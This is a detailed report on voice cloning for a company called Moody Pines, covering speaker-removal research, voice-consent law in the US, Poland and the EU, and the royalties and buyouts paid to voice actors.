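Speaker removal, or "unlearning", would come closest to real withdrawal for the actor whose recordings are in a lab's corpus. Retraining without her speech barely helps, so Kim and colleagues trained the model to answer in a random voice whenever it received a sample from someone on the removal list. Similarity to the speaker's real voice fell from 0.708 to 0.169 for the 10 removed speakers, about the level for two unrelated people, but only from 0.649 to 0.631 for everyone else. Human listeners also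 heard little resemblance to the removed speakers. The method also worked for a person whose speech was not in the training data.

*Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) reports much weaker results when this method was rebuilt on another model. Similarity fell only from 0.657 to 0.510, and clones of other people's voices got noticeably worse. The training took 430 hours on two graphics processors, and a lab would have to train again whenever somebody new opted out.

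Their own method needs no training and only one recording of the person. While the model generates speech, the software compares the model's internal activity *x* with the average activity *p* for 30 other speakers. The person differs from the average in the direction *s = (x − p) / |x − p|*. The software removes the activity in that direction by replacing *x* with *x − 1.2(x·s)s*, but only at the layers and steps where the person stands out most. Similarity fell from 0.657 to 0.477 for speakers in the training data and from 0.668 to 0.488 for others. These clones should sound less like the person, but some resemblance probably remains. Because the method works while the model is running, a lab can apply it only on its own servers.

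Lertpetchpun and colleagues changed a voice-cloning model's weights to remove speakers, and tested how well this worked as they removed more of them. They measured how well similarity scores separated clones of removed speakers from clones of everyone else, where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. The best method scored 0.95 with one speaker removed, 0.77 with 15 and 0.64 with 100. They used no human listeners and tested only one model, so other systems may do better or worse.

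They also tested a simple filter that checks each voice sample against the removal list and substitutes another voice if it finds a match. When software did the matching, the filter was useless because it replaced permitted speakers as well as removed ones. When given each speaker's true identity, it scored 0.90 or more. This is another reason hosted clones are easier to control. Moody Pines knows whose voice each clone copies and can delete the right one, whereas a lab that accepts samples from the public has to guess who is speaking.

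Kim and colleagues warn that blocking one person's voice could also restrict others with similar voices, and Kato's results suggest that for any voice actor, several other people are likely to have voices much like theirs. If the navigation actor got a lab to block her voice, the lab's model might no longer produce a good clone of a colleague's voice.

Moody Pines' catalogue of several dozen voices falls between the 15 speakers for whom removal partly worked and the 100 for whom it mostly failed. Lertpetchpun and colleagues also found that speakers were harder to remove if the model had been trained on their speech, which is the case for every actor in a training corpus. A lab might be able to honour a removal request from one actor, but probably not from all of them at once.

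## What the law says about consent to copy a voice

Moody Pines pays for permissions that some competitors do without. If the law penalised those competitors, or made their voices riskier to buy, Moody Pines would have an advantage even if its own voices sounded no better. The law gives it that advantage in the United States and Poland, but a narrower one than the company might hope for.

The law distinguishes between copying an actor's recording, training a model on it, and selling speech that imitates her. Copyright deals mainly with the recording, while publicity rights in the US and personal rights in Poland deal with her identity. Training doesn't fit neatly under either, and it is also where competitors save the most by not asking for consent.

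### Lehrman v. Lovo

The most useful American ruling on consent to copy a voice is Judge Oetken's *Opinion and Order* (2025) in Paul Skye Lehrman and Linnea Sage's case against Lovo. The two actors say that Lovo approached them anonymously on Fiverr, a freelance website, and paid Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400 for research and test recordings. Lovo sold clones of their voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman.

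Lovo asked the court to dismiss the case before trial. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' account is true and asks only whether the law would give them a remedy. Oetken decided as follows in July 2025:

| Claim | What the actors objected to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Lovo used the recordings beyond what it had promised | Could proceed |
| New York Civil Rights Law | Lovo sold their voices without written consent | Could proceed |
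| New York consumer law | Lovo told customers they were getting full commercial rights | Could proceed |
| Copyright: original recording | Lovo played part of Sage's recording in its marketing | Could proceed |
| Copyright: training | Lovo trained its model on the recordings | Dismissed, but the actors could try again |
| Copyright: clones | The clones imitated their voices, and Lovo let customers use them | Dismissed |
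| Federal trademark and advertising law | Lovo suggested a false connection with the actors and misled buyers | Dismissed |
| Fraud, unjust enrichment, conversion, unfair competition | Various | Dismissed |

The ruling relied mainly on New York's Civil Rights Law, which prohibits using a living person's voice for advertising or trade in the state without her written consent. Lovo argued that the law doesn't cover digital replicas of living people, because a later amendment mentions only replicas of the dead. Oetken disagreed. New York's highest court had already held that a computer-generated image can count as a portrait, and he saw no reason to treat voices differently. Giving the clones invented names did not defeat the claim. The one-year time limit did not defeat it at this stage either, because a clone keeps producing new speech and each new use may restart the limit.

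Copyright law helped the actors much less. It protects the sounds in a recording, but the statute expressly allows someone else to make a new recording that imitates those sounds. A clone that speaks new sentences is therefore not an infringing copy, however closely it resembles the actor's voice.

The trademark claim failed because the actors were selling their voices as a service and had not shown that the voices served mainly as brands. Oetken worried that if the claim succeeded, a newcomer who happened to sound like Lehrman could be sued just for working.

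The consumer-law claim is probably the most interesting one for a company that sells licensed voices. Oetken reasoned that Lovo's customers could themselves be liable under the Civil Rights Law, so they received something worth less than Lovo promised. He also let the actors sue as competitors who had lost sales because of that promise. Moody Pines might be able to make the same argument against a rival that sells voices it has no right to sell, but it would have to show that it lost customers as a result.

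The contract claim could proceed based on a few chat messages in which Lovo's people had agreed to limit how the recordings were used. Likewise, if a producer at Moody Pines casually assures an actor that nobody will use her voice in adverts, she may be able to hold the company to it.

None of these claims reached trial. Lehrman and Sage filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025, and Lovo again asked the judge to dismiss the training claim, according to the case history on the legal blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World. Lovo then filed for liquidation in May 2026, and Oetken paused the case less than three weeks before a hearing on the request to dismiss. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) lists $245,224 in assets and $17,788 in liabilities. But the filing is listed as a "no-asset" case, in which creditors can expect little or nothing, according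 to the Miami Herald's *AI voice cloning firm Lovo Inc. collapses in Chapter 7 bankruptcy*.

The ruling helps performers, but it is one trial judge's view of claims that nobody has yet proved. It also shows that a good claim may be worth little against a small company.

### Training on public recordings

The bankruptcy left the training question unanswered. Oetken had dismissed the original claim because the actors didn't explain what training involves or which of their rights it infringed. Lovo said the amended claim still didn't describe any copying of the actual sounds in their recordings, according to MLex's *Lovo moves to dismiss amended US infringement claims from voice actors* (2025).

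Even if training involves copying, it may be legal as fair use, an exception in US copyright law that depends partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. Oetken noted that in June 2025 a judge in California had found training on books to be fair use, in a case against Anthropic. He left the question open for Lovo. A voice actor might have a stronger argument about market effect than a novelist, since a speech model can compete directly for her next job.

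How a developer obtained the recordings also matters. In October 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a lawsuit against ByteDance, TikTok's owner, over training video models on millions of YouTube videos. According to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*, the judge found it plausible that ByteDance bypassed some of YouTube's technical protections. A developer that scrapes speech from YouTube could face a similar claim even if the training itself is fair use.

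Clients often own the recordings they commission, as Oetken observed, so a narrator may have no copyright to enforce. Copyright would let her publisher sue the developer or, if her contract allows it, earn income by licensing the audiobook for training without her consent.

This may be why narrators and broadcasters have turned to an Illinois biometric data law that requires companies to get written permission before collecting someone's voiceprint. In May 2026, a group including the audiobook narrators Lindsey Dorcus and Victoria Nassif sued Google. The same plaintiffs brought related cases against ElevenLabs, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and others, according to Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI*. The *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026) defines a voiceprint as a mathematical capture of features such as pitch and timbre, which sounds a lot like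 the speaker embeddings that many text-to-speech systems use.

By August, Google and Meta had asked the judges to dismiss the cases against them (MediaPost, *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits*, 2026). According to Drecksler's *Google and Meta move to dismiss voice actors' AI training suits* (2026), Google said it trains on licensed YouTube content and that the plaintiffs hadn't alleged facts showing it extracts voiceprints. The plaintiffs are partly guessing because, as they admit, the companies have never disclosed where their training audio came from.

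*Delgado v. Meta* also suggests that the voiceprint argument is worth taking seriously, because a federal court in California refused to rule for Meta before trial. In *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg takes this to mean that companies face a real risk if they process voice data in a way that could identify people, even if they never identify anyone. Moody Pines would face the same risk with an actor from Illinois, but it could put the written permission in her licence. A company that scraped her voice would have no obvious way to get permission afterwards.

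### A licensed voice that sounds like someone else

David Greene, a former host of NPR's *Morning Edition*, sued Google on 23 January 2026 over the male host's voice in NotebookLM, its tool for turning documents into podcast-style conversations. He says Google trained on his broadcasts, and that the voice sounds like him regardless of how Google made it. Google says the voice is based on a paid professional actor, according to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*. If that is true, Google was sued despite doing roughly what Moody Pines does.

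Google moved the case to federal court, but Judge Charles Breyer sent it back to California state court in July. He held that copyright law doesn't displace Greene's claims because they concern how the product sounds, not the recordings used to train it (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Google suffers another legal setback*, 2026). In October a California judge rejected Google's argument that the claims were legally inadequate (Coats, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*, 2026). Nobody has yet ruled on whether the voice is Greene's.

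His evidence that Google trained the voice on his recordings may not be strong, since the forensic analysis cited in the complaint gave only 53–60% confidence. But he may not need to prove training. California has a statute on the commercial use of a person's voice and a separate right made by judges. In Bette Midler's case, a federal appeals court held that the statute covered only her actual voice, but that the judge-made right covered a deliberate imitation of a widely known singer.

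A contract with its actor would help Google show that it hadn't set out to copy Greene. It wouldn't be a complete defence, because a company can hire an actor because she sounds like somebody famous. Moody Pines could reduce the risk by keeping copies of the casting brief, the actor's earlier work and the recordings of her sessions. An ordinary narrator would probably find it harder than Greene to win under Midler's rule, since few listeners know her name.

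Musicians are testing how far publicity rights go. Jason Isbell and others have sued the music generator Suno in Massachusetts, accusing it of exploiting their identities, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*. They object that users can type in an artist's name and get songs that evoke that artist. A judge let the case continue in November, according to *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026).

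### Digital replica contracts in New York and California

Both states also regulate what a performer can sign away. Since January 2025, a clause in a performer's contract that permits a digital replica is unenforceable if all of these are true:

- the replica would replace work that the performer would otherwise have done in person;
- the contract doesn't describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms;
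- neither a lawyer nor a union represented the performer in the way the law requires.

A buyout for "any use in any medium" is therefore risky for the buyer unless the actor had proper representation. Podsiadło's marketplace would suit these rules. A proposal for a museum audio guide that runs for two years describes the use quite specifically, so the licence should be enforceable even if the actor negotiated it without representation. A general permission to use her voice clone in "digital services" might not be.

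These laws give less protection to actors who sell recordings for a training corpus. A digital replica has to be recognisable as a particular person, and a base model trained on hundreds of speakers may never produce such a voice. The contract rules also don't cover a company that scraped an actor's voice and has no contract with her, so she would have to rely on publicity rights.

The NO FAKES bill would create a federal right over digital replicas of a person's voice or likeness. It would limit a living adult's licence to ten years and require a signed contract with a reasonably specific description of the uses. Its sponsors reintroduced it in April 2025, and it had not become law by July 2025, when the law firm Sheppard Mullin discussed it alongside the Lovo ruling. If Congress passed it, Moody Pines would have to change very little, while a company with perpetual buyouts might have to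 renegotiate them. Without it, a performer's protection depends on which state's law applies.

### Personal rights and performers' rights in Poland

Article 23 of the Polish Civil Code protects "personal interests" such as dignity, name and image, and the list is open, so courts can add a voice to it. Under Article 24, anyone who infringes such an interest has to show that the act was lawful, most obviously by showing consent. The injured person can demand that the infringement stop and ask for an apology and money.

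Jarosław Łukomski won against JFC Polska this way in November. The judge didn't require fame, so her reasoning protects ordinary performers better than the rule in Midler's case. Polish buyers of licensed voices therefore have the same problem as Google, possibly a worse one, since listeners could recognise any working lektor in the voice.

Poland's copyright act also gives performers, including actors and reciters, separate rights to control the recording and copying of their performances. A contract covers only the kinds of use that it names and that were known when the parties signed it. A studio with a broad contract from 2005 would therefore struggle to argue that the actor had agreed to voice cloning. But these rights cover only performances of works, and an actor reading unrelated sentences for a speech corpus may not be performing a work. A clone's new sentences also aren't copies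 of her old performance. In both cases, personal rights look like the safer basis for a claim.

EU copyright law lets companies copy material they can lawfully access for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rights holder has opted out. Poland added this exception to its own law in 2024. It is disputed whether the exception covers training generative models, and in 2025 a Hungarian court referred a version of the question to the EU's Court of Justice in a case against Google. If the exception does apply, Moody Pines would be paying to train on voices when its competitors could legally train on public recordings for free, provided no rights holder had opted out.

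### Data protection and the right to change one's mind

A recording of an identifiable person is also personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so a company needs a legal ground to process it. The main grounds that could apply here are the person's consent, a contract with her that requires the processing, and the company's "legitimate interests" if these outweigh hers.

A company that asks for consent can be in a weaker position than one that doesn't. An actor can withdraw her consent at any time, and withdrawing it has to be as easy as giving it. The company's earlier use of her data remains lawful, but it has to stop using the data and usually has to delete it, unless another legal ground applies. A company that scrapes public audio would probably rely on legitimate interests instead, so the speaker would have no consent to withdraw, although she could still object.

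Moody Pines could rely on its contract for most of the work, but that may not be enough for a voiceprint. The GDPR treats biometric data used to identify someone as especially sensitive and generally requires explicit consent to use it. Whether the data inside a voice clone counts as such data depends on what the company uses it for. Checking suspicious recordings against its actors' embeddings, for example, clearly involves identifying people.

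Withdrawn consent is a bigger problem for a lab that has trained a model on a corpus than for Moody Pines with a hosted clone. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that regulators can order a company to delete a model developed unlawfully. A lab that licensed its recordings could defend itself to a regulator better than one that scraped them, but it would want to know what happens if an actor changes her mind. A good corpus contract should specify which legal ground each side relies on.

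### The duty to label synthetic speech

The EU's AI Act applies the same rules to licensed and unlicensed voices. Under Article 50, companies that provide systems that generate synthetic audio have to mark the output so that software can detect it. Customers who publish a deepfake have to tell people that it is artificial. Under the Act, both duties start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed allowing more time for the marking duty, but only for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026. Moody Pines' voice technology had not yet been deployed in June 2026, so it would probably have to comply from launch.

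The duty may be slightly heavier for Moody Pines' customers. The Act defines a deepfake partly by its resemblance to a real person, and a clone of a named actor fits that description better than a designed voice that belongs to nobody. The actor's consent doesn't remove the duty, so an advertiser couldn't let listeners believe that the actor recorded the ad in a studio.

### What a licence protects against

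A well-written licence removes the most serious risk, a claim by the person whose voice the buyer is knowingly using. It supplies the written consent required in New York and the justification needed under Polish law, and it can include the permission needed in Illinois. It also protects customers, so Moody Pines can sell that protection. Its value depends partly on the seller, because if a clone led to a lawsuit, a customer might prefer a promise of compensation from ElevenLabs, which could afford to pay, to the same promise from a start-up.

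The licence doesn't protect against a stranger who sounds like the actor, and it can't stop the actor from using her data protection rights. It also covers only the recordings it names. If Moody Pines built its clones on another company's base model, it would take on any legal uncertainty about how that model was trained.

The courts have not yet decided whether companies may train on public recordings without permission, which is the question that matters most for costs. If they allow it, Moody Pines will keep paying for speech that its larger competitors get free, and its legal advantage will be limited to recognisable voices. If they require permission, the large companies will need more licensed speech than several dozen actors can supply. They can afford to buy it, and Moody Pines already plans to sell corpora, so such a ruling might help the company more as a supplier to its competitors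 than as a rival.

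## Whether licensing a voice pays performers

A company that wants to clone an actor's voice often needs her permission, but the law doesn't set a price for it, and Moody Pines has published no rates. Comparable schemes pay anything from a few cents for several minutes of speech to tens of thousands of dollars for an exclusive clone. Whether an actor ends up better off also depends on how much work she loses to the clone.

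### Fees for recordings and clones

Some of the most detailed rates come from *For the Record*, a webinar in which Voices, an online voiceover marketplace, encouraged actors to apply for AI jobs. Victoria Lynn Carol, a full-time voice actress on the panel, said her early jobs recording training data paid about $1,000 to $2,000. She now asks for at least $25,000 for a clone, an exclusive deal or a licence with no end date. Some companies offer her $50,000 or more for exclusive use of one style of delivery.

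Another panellist, Jeffrey Armour, had recorded almost 20 hours of training data in six months. He warned that each finished hour takes about three hours of work, so a hypothetical offer of $300 per finished hour would pay about $100 per hour worked. Companies can often use these recordings forever, so most corpus work is in practice a buyout. Ethovox is an exception because it shares revenue with performers. If its model brought in $10 million, performers would split at least $360,000, of which someone who had recorded 5 of 1,000 hours would get $1,800.

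A few jobs pay far more. 404 Media's *Voiceover Artists Weigh the 'Faustian Bargain' of Lending Their Talents to AI* describes a vaguely titled "Technology Company AI Project" that offered up to $80,000 for 19 hours of work. By comparison, a national advertising campaign for a big brand might pay $6,000.

Exclusivity raises the price because the actor has to give up other work. Voices received bids of about $80,000 to $110,000 for one clone with a year's exclusivity, although these are only asking prices. Demand for such deals seems high. Voices' *Amplified 2026* (2026), which surveyed 700 business leaders and consumers, reports that 77% of decision-makers want exclusive rights to AI voices. But Carol often turns exclusivity down. She would probably accept it for an in-car voice, at $50,000 to $100,000 and for two years at most.

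Voices has an interest in making this work sound lucrative, but most of its audience had earned nothing from it. Of the people who registered, 58% had never applied for an AI job on the site, and another 21% had applied and heard nothing back. At the low end of pay, Lehrman and Sage say they got $1,200 and $400 for the recordings that Lovo turned into clones.

### What ElevenLabs and Voice-Swap pay

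ElevenLabs pays royalties when its customers generate speech with a clone of a performer's voice. By November 2025, it had paid $11 million in total. Six months later, the total was over $22 million, and more than 10,400 people were earning royalties. That is an average of about $2,100 each since the payments began, and about $175 a month each over the latest six months.

The typical earner probably gets much less than the average, though ElevenLabs' announcement doesn't give a median. Stripe's *Behind the scenes* reports that some top earners made more than $10,000 a month when the total was $4 million. If 100 people had each earned $10,000 a month throughout the latest six months, they would have taken $6 million of the $11 million, and everyone else would have averaged about $80 a month. The number 100 is hypothetical, but the example shows how a small group of high earners can raise the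 average far above what most contributors make.

ElevenLabs does describe some performers who have done well from the library. Jessica Anne Bogart, an animation actor, earned more from it than from her previous five years of acting, though ElevenLabs doesn't say how much. Simon Patrick, who produces audiobooks, makes a full-time living from his clone. Bogart also got studio bookings from people who had found her clone first, so a clone can bring in ordinary work as well as replace it.

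The royalty on each use is small. In a 2025 guide, ElevenLabs gave a default rate of around $0.03 per 1,000 characters, or about 27 cents for a ten-minute script, and said sought-after voices could earn up to $0.20 per 1,000. A 70,000-word novel has roughly 420,000 characters, so the voice's owner would earn about $13 at the default rate. Patrick said that producing an audiobook had cost $3,000 or more per title.

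ElevenLabs' *Voice Library Addendum* (2026) gives performers little certainty about future rates:

- ElevenLabs decides which factors determine the default rate, and its earnings estimates are not guarantees.
- Free users can use the voices, but their use earns the performer nothing.
- Conversational agents earn her at most one cent a minute.
- A longer notice period before she can fully withdraw her voice may earn her a higher rate.
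- Residents of Illinois can't take part, so actors in the state with the strict voiceprint law lose this source of income.

Royalties are also a small part of ElevenLabs' business. Dina (2026), in *ElevenLabs' CEO on $600m revenue and the AI labs*, gives its reported revenue as $600 million. If that is a yearly figure, the latest payouts are a little under 4% of it, though much of the revenue may be unrelated to library voices.

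Music platforms have offered better terms per use. Kits AI's *Kits Creator Voice Library Payment Documentation* (2024) sets a rate of $0.20 for each minute of audio a customer downloads, about seven times ElevenLabs' default rate. But customers on its two cheaper plans could download only 30 or 75 minutes a month. Voice-Swap gave its first singers half of the revenue from their voice models, according to MusicRadar. For session singers, it lists a buyout without attribution. *Voice-Swap gets strategic funding to pay AI voice artists royalties* (Wieduwilt, 2025) reports that the company has 260,000 users but gives no total for payments to artists, so it is unclear whether half of the revenue is a good income or almost nothing.

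### When a royalty beats a buyout

Suppose a company offers an actor $5,000 for all agreed uses of her clone over two years, or a royalty of $0.20 a minute, which is $12 an hour. The royalty pays more once customers have generated enough speech:

*break-even use = buyout ÷ royalty per hour = 5,000 ÷ 12 ≈ 417 hours*

At ElevenLabs' default rate, an hour of speech earns the actor about $1.62, and the break-even point rises to nearly 3,100 hours. Most clones will probably never get that much use, so even a modest buyout is usually the better choice for an actor at that rate. The buyout is also guaranteed, unlike the royalty.

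Now suppose the clone costs her one $400 job for every 50 hours of speech it produces, a loss of $8 an hour. The figures in the table are illustrative and rounded.

| Hours of speech | Buyout | Royalty | Value of lost jobs | Buyout minus lost jobs | Royalty minus lost jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $5,000 | $1,200 | $800 | $4,200 | $400 |
| 417 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $3,300 | $1,700 | $1,700 |
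| 1,000 | $5,000 | $12,000 | $8,000 | –$3,000 | $4,000 |

The lost jobs don't change the point at which the royalty overtakes the buyout, because she loses the same jobs either way. But they can leave her worse off than if she had never licensed her voice. With the buyout, this happens once the clone has produced 625 hours of speech. The royalty covers her losses here, but only because it pays more per hour than she loses in work. If she lost a job for every 25 hours of use, she would lose a net $4 per hour. At ElevenLabs' default rate, the clone would have to produce about 247 hours of speech to make up for one lost $400 job.

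This calculation assumes that she would have kept those jobs by refusing. Suppose the clone produces 1,000 hours of speech and she loses 20 jobs, but 15 of those clients would have switched to another synthetic voice anyway. Licensing then accounts for only five of the lost jobs, worth $2,000, and she comes out $10,000 ahead with the royalty or $3,000 ahead with the buyout. Much of the dispute over licensing is therefore about how many jobs an actor can keep by refusing.

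### The case for refusing

An actor who licenses her voice may be helping her clients to stop hiring her, because they can use the clone at any hour, without a studio and for a fraction of her fee. ElevenLabs advertises its library partly on these grounds, saying that game developers can cast characters "without booking a single studio session".

When an actor licenses her voice, some of the jobs her clone takes would have gone to colleagues, including ones who refused to license theirs. She gets the whole fee but bears only part of the lost income, so licensing can pay for each actor individually even if it leaves actors as a group poorer. Once enough of them have signed, the holdouts lose work anyway and have less reason to keep refusing. This is a good argument for refusing together, through a union or an agency.

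Recording for a training corpus spreads the harm further, because a better base model can replace actors who never recorded for it, in every kind of work the model can do. Performers who contribute recordings can't undo this later.

Licensing voices with consent may even cause performers to lose more work. Moody Pines hopes to sell to buyers who won't use a voice with unclear rights. Without licensed voices, some of those buyers would have to hire a human. The stronger this demand is, the harder it is to argue that the company's customers would have used synthetic voices anyway.

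Some respondents to NAVA's *The State of Voiceover* (2025) said they didn't have a synthetic voice because AI takes work from voice actors or doesn't belong in the arts. The *State of the Industry Report 2025*, based on a survey of voice artists who subscribe to a British voiceover site, found that 28% wanted to avoid voice cloning altogether, up from 13% a year earlier. Only 3% saw it as a source of easy passive income, down from about 10%, but 38% would consider it with proper controls. The report doesn't give the number of respondents.

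The British agency Loud and Clear Voices (2025) states on its website that none of its artists consent to digital cloning or synthesis of their voices, and that any change requires its directors' written agreement. The agency therefore refuses by default but could still accept a good offer.

The British performers' union Equity held a much larger vote in December 2025, but it was about digital scanning, not voice licences. According to the law firm Wiggin, Equity asked members if they were "prepared to refuse to be digitally scanned on set" in order to win proper safeguards on AI, and 99.6% of those who voted said yes. C21Media reports that 75.1% of the 7,732 eligible actors, stunt performers and dancers in film and television took part, so about two dozen people voted no. The ballot was non-binding, and members supported refusing scans to get better terms, not refusing them permanently.

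### Consent and a share of the income

The usual reply is that companies will make synthetic voices whether or not a particular actor takes part. Michael Kaplan, another of the actors on Voices' panel, said he and his father, also a voice actor, had concluded that "there's no way to fight this" and decided to learn to work with it. SAG-AFTRA made a more careful version of the argument when it told members that not all voice actors will want to work with AI companies, but that agreements like the one with Ethovox protect and pay those who do.

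The reply is strong for corpora and ordinary voices. Developers already have capable base models and thousands of voices to offer, so one more warm, middle-aged narrator who refuses will hardly slow them down, and she loses the fee. The reply is weaker for a voice that clients ask for by name. A company that copies that voice without permission risks a lawsuit, so the actor has something to withhold and should charge accordingly.

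Many performers seem open to licensing their voices in principle. In a 2025 survey by the National Association of Voice Actors, 60% of respondents said they would be open to having a synthetic version of their voice "created ethically" (NAVA, 2025). The word "ethically" probably accounts for some of that support, since respondents could imagine whatever terms they liked. Some who said yes might still reject a rate of 27 cents for ten minutes.

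Performers are better off with consent and a share of the income than with neither, but they have other options. Equity's members may get better terms if they first refuse together. A performer negotiating alone could ask for a guaranteed minimum plus a royalty, and keep the kinds of work that earn most of her income out of the license.

### OFF Radio Kraków

In October 2024, the Polish public broadcaster Radio Kraków relaunched its OFF channel with three AI presenters, Emi, Kuba and Alex. According to Notes from Poland, it had ended the contracts of about a dozen people in August, some of whom had worked there for almost ten years. The editor-in-chief, Marcin Pulit, said they were outside contractors and the channel had almost no listeners. He also said the idea of using AI came up only later, while the station was preparing the relaunch.

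Mateusz Demski, one of the former presenters, started a petition to bring back human presenters. It had nearly 20,700 signatures two days after the launch, according to Radio World's *AI Presenters Spark Backlash in Poland*. The station had planned to review the experiment after three months, but it dropped the AI presenters after about a week.

Both sides can use this example. Demski and his colleagues lost their work to invented characters, so refusing to license their own voices would not obviously have protected them. Public pressure ended the experiment quickly, however, which suggests that synthetic voices aren't always inevitable. But a state-owned station is unusually exposed to such pressure, and few people will petition against a synthetic voice in a company training video.

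### Evidence on lost work and earnings

Nearly 15% of voice actors in NAVA's 2025 survey said they had lost work to synthetic voices. The true share could be higher, because clients don't have to explain why they stop hiring an actor. In NAVA's *The State of Voiceover* (2026), some actors said their client had told them about the switch, while others said the work had stopped with little or no notice. Some had heard a synthetic version of their own voice in use.

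The share could also be too high. NAVA recruited the 1,379 respondents to its 2026 survey through social media, voiceover groups on Facebook and its own contact list. People worried about AI may be more likely to answer, and some actors may blame AI for jobs they lost for other reasons.

In the *State of the Industry Report 2025*, about 65% of the British performers surveyed reported lower income, while nearly 25% reported an increase, up from 13% a year earlier. The survey can't show how much of the decline is due to AI, and some respondents blamed an overcrowded market and other industry problems. Respondents had also come to depend more on other work, with only 30% earning over 95% of their income from voiceover, compared with around 40% two years before.

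The losses seem to be mostly in small jobs. Carol told Voices that work paying $100 or less had decreased significantly, while jobs at $200 to $500 and above still seemed to be there. Clients also used to ask her for a scratch read, a rough recording to edit a video around, but now they often arrive with a nearly finished video. Fortune (2024) reported that some game studios were using AI for scratch reads, and her clients may be doing the same. If so, beginners probably suffer most, because many of them start with small jobs.

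However, some uses of a clone don't replace a job. Patrick's daughter had her first novel read by a synthetic voice because a normal audiobook production wasn't feasible, so no narrator lost a booking. The same is true of many hobby videos and small games. An actor could earn a little and lose almost nothing if her clone does mostly this kind of work, but she could lose her best clients if it reads corporate training scripts.

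None of this shows how licensing affects an actor's total income over time. NAVA collects no names or email addresses, so it can't follow individual respondents from one survey to the next. Moody Pines could collect better evidence by asking its several dozen artists each year what they earned from their licences and from ordinary recording work, and publishing the median of each.
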